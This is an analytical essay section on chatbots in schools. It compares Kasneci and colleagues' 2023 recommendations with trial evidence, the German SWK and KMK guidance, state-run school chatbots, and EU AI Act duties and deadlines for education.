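In the 2023 TUM interview, Kasneci said that ChatGPT and similar programs could make education more equitable, because anyone with internet access could learn from them, whatever the quality of their country's schools. By 2026 she feared a new divide, in which pupils with solid knowledge and support at home are more likely to use AI productively, while those who lack the basics may be tempted to let it do the task for them. She therefore wants all pupils to learn systematically about AI, ideally by secondary school.

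The Sierra Leone trial supports both views, because they concern different gaps. Qualified teachers are scarce there, and Google and Fab AI estimate that pupils made 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, so AI might help to narrow the gap between countries. Within classes, the gap grew, because the benefit was 0.195 standard deviations larger for each standard deviation higher a pupil had started. If this held across the whole range, a pupil who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06 standard deviations, while one who started one standard deviation above gained about 0.45.

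In Turkey, AI narrowed the differences between pupils during practice, but not in the exam afterwards. A teacher who looked only at the practice work would have thought that the weaker pupils were catching up. PEER is free and open to everyone, yet most submissions came from academic secondary schools. This evidence fits Kasneci's later worry about pupils in the same school system better than her earlier hope. Lessons about AI may help, but pupils also need to learn the basics they lack, such as fractions.

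### Exams that a chatbot can pass

If pupils can hand in work that a chatbot wrote, teachers need another way to find out what they have learned. One option is to detect machine-written text. Kasneci and her co-authors mention GPTZero, which relies on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. LLMs favour likely words, so a predictable text may come from a machine. But a pupil's plain writing is predictable too, and a pupil who rewrites a chatbot's sentences makes them less predictable. They also describe watermarks, which steer a model towards word combinations that people rarely use. These only work if the company that runs the model adds them.

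Kasneci and her co-authors asked for more research on detection but rightly put more hope in new curricula and tasks. Even a perfect detector can only show that a pupil did not write the text, and an imperfect one leads to false accusations. Having pupils find the weak arguments in a chatbot's essay at least gives them something to learn, although a chatbot can do that task too.

In *ChatGPT*, a set of slides from March 2023, Krusche and Kasneci (2023) offered for discussion the thesis that ChatGPT cannot pass a good exam. They suggested that exams should test critical thinking, creativity, collaboration and communication. The thesis was already doubtful at the time, since the same slides link to a news report about ChatGPT and a law exam in Minnesota.

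As a claim about exam questions, the thesis is wrong in late 2026, because leading models can answer almost any written question a school might set, including ones that call for critical or creative thinking. If good exams had to be ones that these models fail, schools would have hardly any good written exams left. The thesis is also wrong about what an exam is for. A times-table test is useful for eight-year-olds even though a calculator would get full marks, because the teacher wants to know what the child can do. In Turkey, researchers found the harm from GPT Base through an ordinary maths exam taken without laptops.

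The conditions under which pupils work matter more. Pupils can write under supervision or explain their reasoning aloud, and teachers can still easily observe collaboration and spoken communication in person. But giving 75 pupils a ten-minute oral exam each takes twelve and a half hours. For essays, it would take less of the teacher's time to have pupils write the first draft in class without devices, hand in a copy, and then revise the draft at home with PEER. The teacher would see what each pupil can do alone, and every pupil would have to write before asking for feedback.

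## Rules for schools, and how German and European policy compares

Kasneci and colleagues wanted institutions to decide in advance whether a school may use an AI tool, who pays for it and what happens to the pupils' texts. A school would write a data policy that complies with laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and states which pupil data it collects, where it stores them and what it uses them for. It would inform pupils and families and get their consent before collecting any data. It would also audit its data protections regularly and have a plan for responding to leaks.

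A pupil's essay on school starting times might mention that she looks after her sick father every morning. Under a good policy, the teacher knows whether the essay may go to an outside company, an auditor can check whether the company deleted it on time, and someone is assigned in the incident plan to call the family if it leaks.

Kasneci and her co-authors proposed protocols and standards for fact-checking to deal with wrong output. They also wanted governance frameworks, meaning policies, procedures and controls that keep data collection and use within the rules. Schools could save money by sharing cloud computing and partnering with companies, research institutes and public bodies. Governments might have to regulate access so that every interested school can afford LLMs. They warned that the technology may otherwise widen the education gap "like no other technology before it".

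Most of this is good practice for any software that handles personal data. Consent is the part least suited to schools. Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if people can freely refuse, and a family can hardly refuse when the rest of the class is using the tool. A school therefore needs either an equally good task without AI for those who refuse, or a legal basis other than consent, such as a provision in the state's school law.

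Kasneci and colleagues name no authority to check the audits and no penalty for a school or company that ignores the rules. This is understandable in a paper for international readers, which mentions American privacy laws alongside the GDPR. Head teachers can learn from the paper how to handle data carefully, but it rules out no use of LLMs and sets no minimum age, which is harder to excuse. It lists semi-automated grading and learning plans based on pupils' answers among the opportunities, and it suggests that elementary school pupils could get grammar corrections and summaries of difficult texts.

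### Sixteen states, one set of recommendations

In Germany, the 16 states run the schools. Their ministers coordinate in the Kultusministerkonferenz (KMK), but each state has to put joint recommendations into practice itself. The education ministers now meet as the Bildungsministerkonferenz, which is part of the KMK (Middendorf, 2025, *Schule und KI*).

The KMK's independent scientific advisers, the Ständige Wissenschaftliche Kommission der Kultusministerkonferenz (SWK), published *Large Language Models und ihre Potenziale im Bildungssystem* in January 2024. These 16 education researchers considered a ban neither appropriate nor realistic. They proposed a transitional phase in which schools and researchers would systematically test LLMs and talk openly about mistakes. On 10 October 2024, the ministers followed with recommendations for education authorities, the *Handlungsempfehlung für die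 Bildungsverwaltung zum Umgang mit Künstlicher Intelligenz in schulischen Bildungsprozessen*.

| | Kasneci and colleagues, 2023 | SWK, January 2024 | KMK, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Uses for every age group; no limit | Largely no LLMs in primary school and early secondary school; regular writing support from about Year 8 | Questions the SWK's limit and sets none |
| Training | Ongoing, based on needs and real cases | Rapid expansion with researchers and state institutes | AI in all three phases of teacher education |
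| Examinations | Creative tasks with LLMs; semi-automated grading as an opportunity | Some parts with AI and some without; people responsible for grades | Replace or rework formats that cannot ensure independent work; only teachers grade |
| Data protection | Policies, consent, audits, incident plans | LLMs built into school platforms, or public alternatives | Free, compliant access through a joint system of the states |

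### The dispute about age

The SWK bases its age limit on how children learn to write. Pupils at the start of secondary school find it very hard to combine planning, formulating, putting the words down and revising. By about Year 10, most have routines that free up working memory for planning and revision. Pupils need both skills to judge a text, including one from a chatbot, so a child who lets an LLM write too early may never learn to check what it writes. The SWK adds that writing helps pupils learn the subject they are writing about, and cites a meta-analysis that found medium-sized effects.

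Under its plan, pupils would use LLMs only under very close guidance in the first years of secondary school. From Year 8, at about 13 or 14, schools would consider having pupils use them regularly as writing support in every subject with written work. In the upper years, pupils could use LLMs for many kinds of text but would still write some without them.

This is a good argument against letting a ten-year-old have an LLM write an essay, but a weaker one against letting the child get feedback on their own essay, so the SWK's rule goes further than its reasoning supports. The commission also acknowledged that there were no firm findings yet on how LLMs affect learning.

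The KMK replied that the limit needs discussion. Germany's results in PISA 2022, the international school test, suggested a need for more focus on basic skills, and the ministers expect that adaptive and AI-supported materials can help with these. But the research they can point to concerns intelligent tutoring systems built around a learner model, and they concede that the evidence on learning with generative AI is still insufficient. The SWK also supports tutoring systems, so the ministers' argument does little to counter its advice on LLMs.

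As a result, the national recommendations contain no age limit. In 2026, Kasneci advised building basic skills first. The SWK's sequence is closer to that advice than to the 2023 paper, whose list of opportunities begins with elementary school.

### Training and examinations

All three documents call for more training. The KMK wants AI included in teachers' university studies, practical training and courses throughout their careers, and says teachers need the resources and freedom to learn. It doesn't specify a number of hours, which leaves the same gap as the incentives in the 2023 paper. New standards may not be enough. The SWK points out that curricula have required spreadsheets for 20 years, yet not all teachers use them well in lessons.

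The German bodies go well beyond Kasneci and her co-authors on examinations. The SWK suggests following the model of the pocket calculator and splitting exams into one part without aids and one with them. In the second part, pupils could show how well they steer and criticise an LLM, and teachers could assess the chat history where data protection law allows it. The KMK considers a general ban on AI in homework neither useful nor enforceable. It wants pupils to present and defend any product they made with AI. It says exam formats that cannot guarantee independent work in a legally sound way must change fundamentally or be abolished.

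The ministers explain that a grade is an administrative act and that only a teacher can give one. They also cite Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions made solely by automated processing when these have legal or similarly serious effects. An LLM may suggest corrections, but a person has to make the final decision.

That is a firmer rule than the "human oversight" of the 2023 paper, though a tired teacher could still approve 25 suggested grades in five minutes. The German Ethics Council, an independent body that advises the government and parliament, offers a useful test. It said in its 2023 statement on humans and machines that delegating tasks to AI must widen people's agency, not reduce it. The KMK uses the Council's ethical standards as a basis for its own work.

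A program that reads a worksheet aloud to a blind pupil passes the test easily. Suggested grades are harder to judge. They may give the teacher time to talk to pupils about their essays, but a teacher who approves them for years may lose the practice needed to overrule them. To apply the test meaningfully to suggested grades, an authority would have to check how often teachers change them and whether they catch the bad ones.

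### State chatbots

Some states dealt with privacy and cost by providing access themselves. By January 2024, Saxony-Anhalt, Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania and Rhineland-Palatinate offered teachers ChatGPT in a form that complied with data protection law, according to the SWK. In October 2024, the states said in the KMK recommendations that they aimed for a joint system with free access for schools everywhere. In the long run, they want a publicly operated LLM trained for teaching, possibly at the FWU, the states' media institute. The FWU has since developed telli, a chatbot for schools.

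A state chatbot is the closest German counterpart to the shared infrastructure and fair access that Kasneci and colleagues proposed. It also improves on their plan because each school no longer has to check a provider's privacy terms, which teachers have little time to do.

But a pupil who uses a general LLM through a state login can still privately ask it for the answer. The SWK wanted authorities to vet LLM systems before schools use them, as some states do with textbooks. The KMK agreed to common standards for testing AI applications, but promised only to consider setting up a procedure for rating their teaching quality. Kasneci's later demand for dedicated educational tools depends on such a procedure, because a school can hardly test for itself whether a tool helps pupils learn.

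Free access also leaves much of the equity problem unsolved. The KMK distinguishes gaps in access, in how pupils use the technology, and in how well they use it for learning. A free chatbot closes the first gap, but the KMK relies mainly on better-trained teachers to close the other two.

The rest is largely advice. In December 2024, Bavaria sent all its schools *Künstliche Intelligenz in der pädagogischen Praxis* (Bayerisches Staatsministerium für Unterricht und Kultus, 2024), a guide to help heads and teachers assess and use AI. In May 2025, the federal research programme on education published a handbook, *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Schule* (Scheiter, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), which summarises research for people working in schools. The states also promised through the KMK to add AI to the curricula of all subjects, but only when they next revise them.

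### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and it fills several gaps in the 2023 paper. It distinguishes providers, usually the companies that put a system on the market, from deployers, such as the schools that use it. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an overview of the law for educational technology, four uses in education count as high-risk:

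- deciding on access or admission;
- evaluating learning outcomes, including to steer how someone learns;
- assessing which level of education is appropriate for someone;
- monitoring tests for prohibited behaviour.

Using a chatbot to draft a history quiz falls outside this list. A program intended to grade the answers would normally fall within it, as would one that chooses each pupil's next exercises from their results. Two of the opportunities in the 2023 paper, semi-automated grading and personalised learning, are therefore in or very near the area that European lawmakers consider most sensitive. PEER is less clear-cut, because its comments also influence what pupils work on next.

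The Act allows high-risk systems if providers and schools meet certain duties. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Schools must follow the provider's instructions, assign someone to oversee the system, monitor it and keep logs. Public schools will typically also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. Kasneci and her co-authors had asked for similar measures, but the Act specifies who must carry them out. National authorities enforce the Act and can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches of these duties.

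Most of these rules will apply to schools later than planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, because technical standards and the national bodies that check compliance were running late.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | Applies since February 2025 |
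| Duty to support staff's AI literacy | Applies since February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
| Duty on providers to mark AI-generated text, images and sound | Applies; the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI-generated intimate images without consent and on child abuse material | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for the four high-risk uses in education | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
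| The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities | Providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 |

The delay matters less for grading in Germany, where the GDPR and the rule that only teachers grade already apply, than for software that steers pupils' learning or monitors them during tests. A system on the market before December 2027 is also exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly, or until August 2030 if it is intended for public authorities. Companies often update LLM tools, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on what counts as a significant change.

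The ban on emotion recognition is already in force and is relevant to Kasneci's work with eye tracking. A reading assistant that uses a child's gaze to detect which words the child finds difficult does not infer an emotion. One that used the same data to infer that the child was angry or embarrassed would probably be illegal in a school. Kasneci and colleagues did not make this distinction in 2023.

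Both rules that took full effect this month affect school life. The new ban, which Limante (2026) includes in a timeline of the Act in *AI in Education*, covers nudification apps. The SWK had already pointed to a case in Spain in which schoolgirls were the victims of fake nude images. The marking duty may help teachers a little with homework, because providers now have to mark generated text so that software can detect it. Pupils can still reword the text, though, so the duty does not make unsupervised essays reliable as exams.

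### AI literacy for staff and pupils

The Act nearly made one of Kasneci's main demands compulsory. It originally required providers and deployers, including schools, to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026 they only have to "take measures to support the development" of it, and the European Union added that they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers wanted to ease the burden, especially on small companies. The change is unfortunate for schools because a single webinar might now satisfy the duty, and the online course for German teachers described earlier raised confidence far more than knowledge.

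The duty does not cover pupils. For them, the European Commission and the OECD have developed the AI Literacy Framework for Primary and Secondary Education. A draft from May 2025 described 22 competences in four areas: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. The draft is much closer to a curriculum than the 2023 paper, which recommends critical thinking and fact-checking but does not specify what pupils should master. UNESCO also published a competency framework for pupils in 2024, alongside the one for teachers (Bundestag research service, 2025).

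The framework is voluntary. The European Union mentions it in the preamble to the amended law as something that the Commission and member states "could take into account". The Commission's ethical guidelines for educators, which it updated in 2026, are not binding either. The KMK adopted the earlier version in 2024 as a basis for the states' work. Pupils in Germany will only get the systematic teaching about AI that Kasneci wants if the states write it into their curricula and set aside lessons for it.

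### Did Kasneci influence these policies?

German policy and the 2023 paper both oppose a general ban and support more training, new kinds of examination, human responsibility and fair access. Many people reached these conclusions at about the same time, so the agreement does not prove that the paper influenced policy. The KMK set up its working group on AI in January 2023, according to the SWK, and the preprint appeared only on 30 January. North Rhine-Westphalia published its guide for schools in February.

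Kasneci's involvement is documented in the SWK paper, which lists her among 15 outside experts who contributed. She was not a member of the commission, and the paper does not show which passages she worked on. It cites *ChatGPT for Good?* for the claim that LLMs have particular potential to get pupils thinking actively and working together, and PEER as an example of how chatbots can give feedback. So the SWK used her work to support claims about the benefits of LLMs, for which *ChatGPT for Good?* had little direct evidence. The SWK paper does not credit her with its rules on age, exams or data protection.

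There is a weak link from there to the ministers, who write in the KMK recommendations that they take up and develop the SWK's ideas. They do not name Kasneci, and they questioned the commission's most distinctive proposal, the age limit. She is also not among the experts listed on the published agenda for a Bundestag committee's session on ChatGPT on 26 April 2023. Michael Sailer co-wrote both the 2023 paper and the federal handbook by Scheiter and colleagues, which shows how small this field is in Germany but not that one text influenced the other.

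There is no documented link between Kasneci's recommendations and the AI Act. The European Commission had already listed education as a high-risk area in its proposal of April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out.
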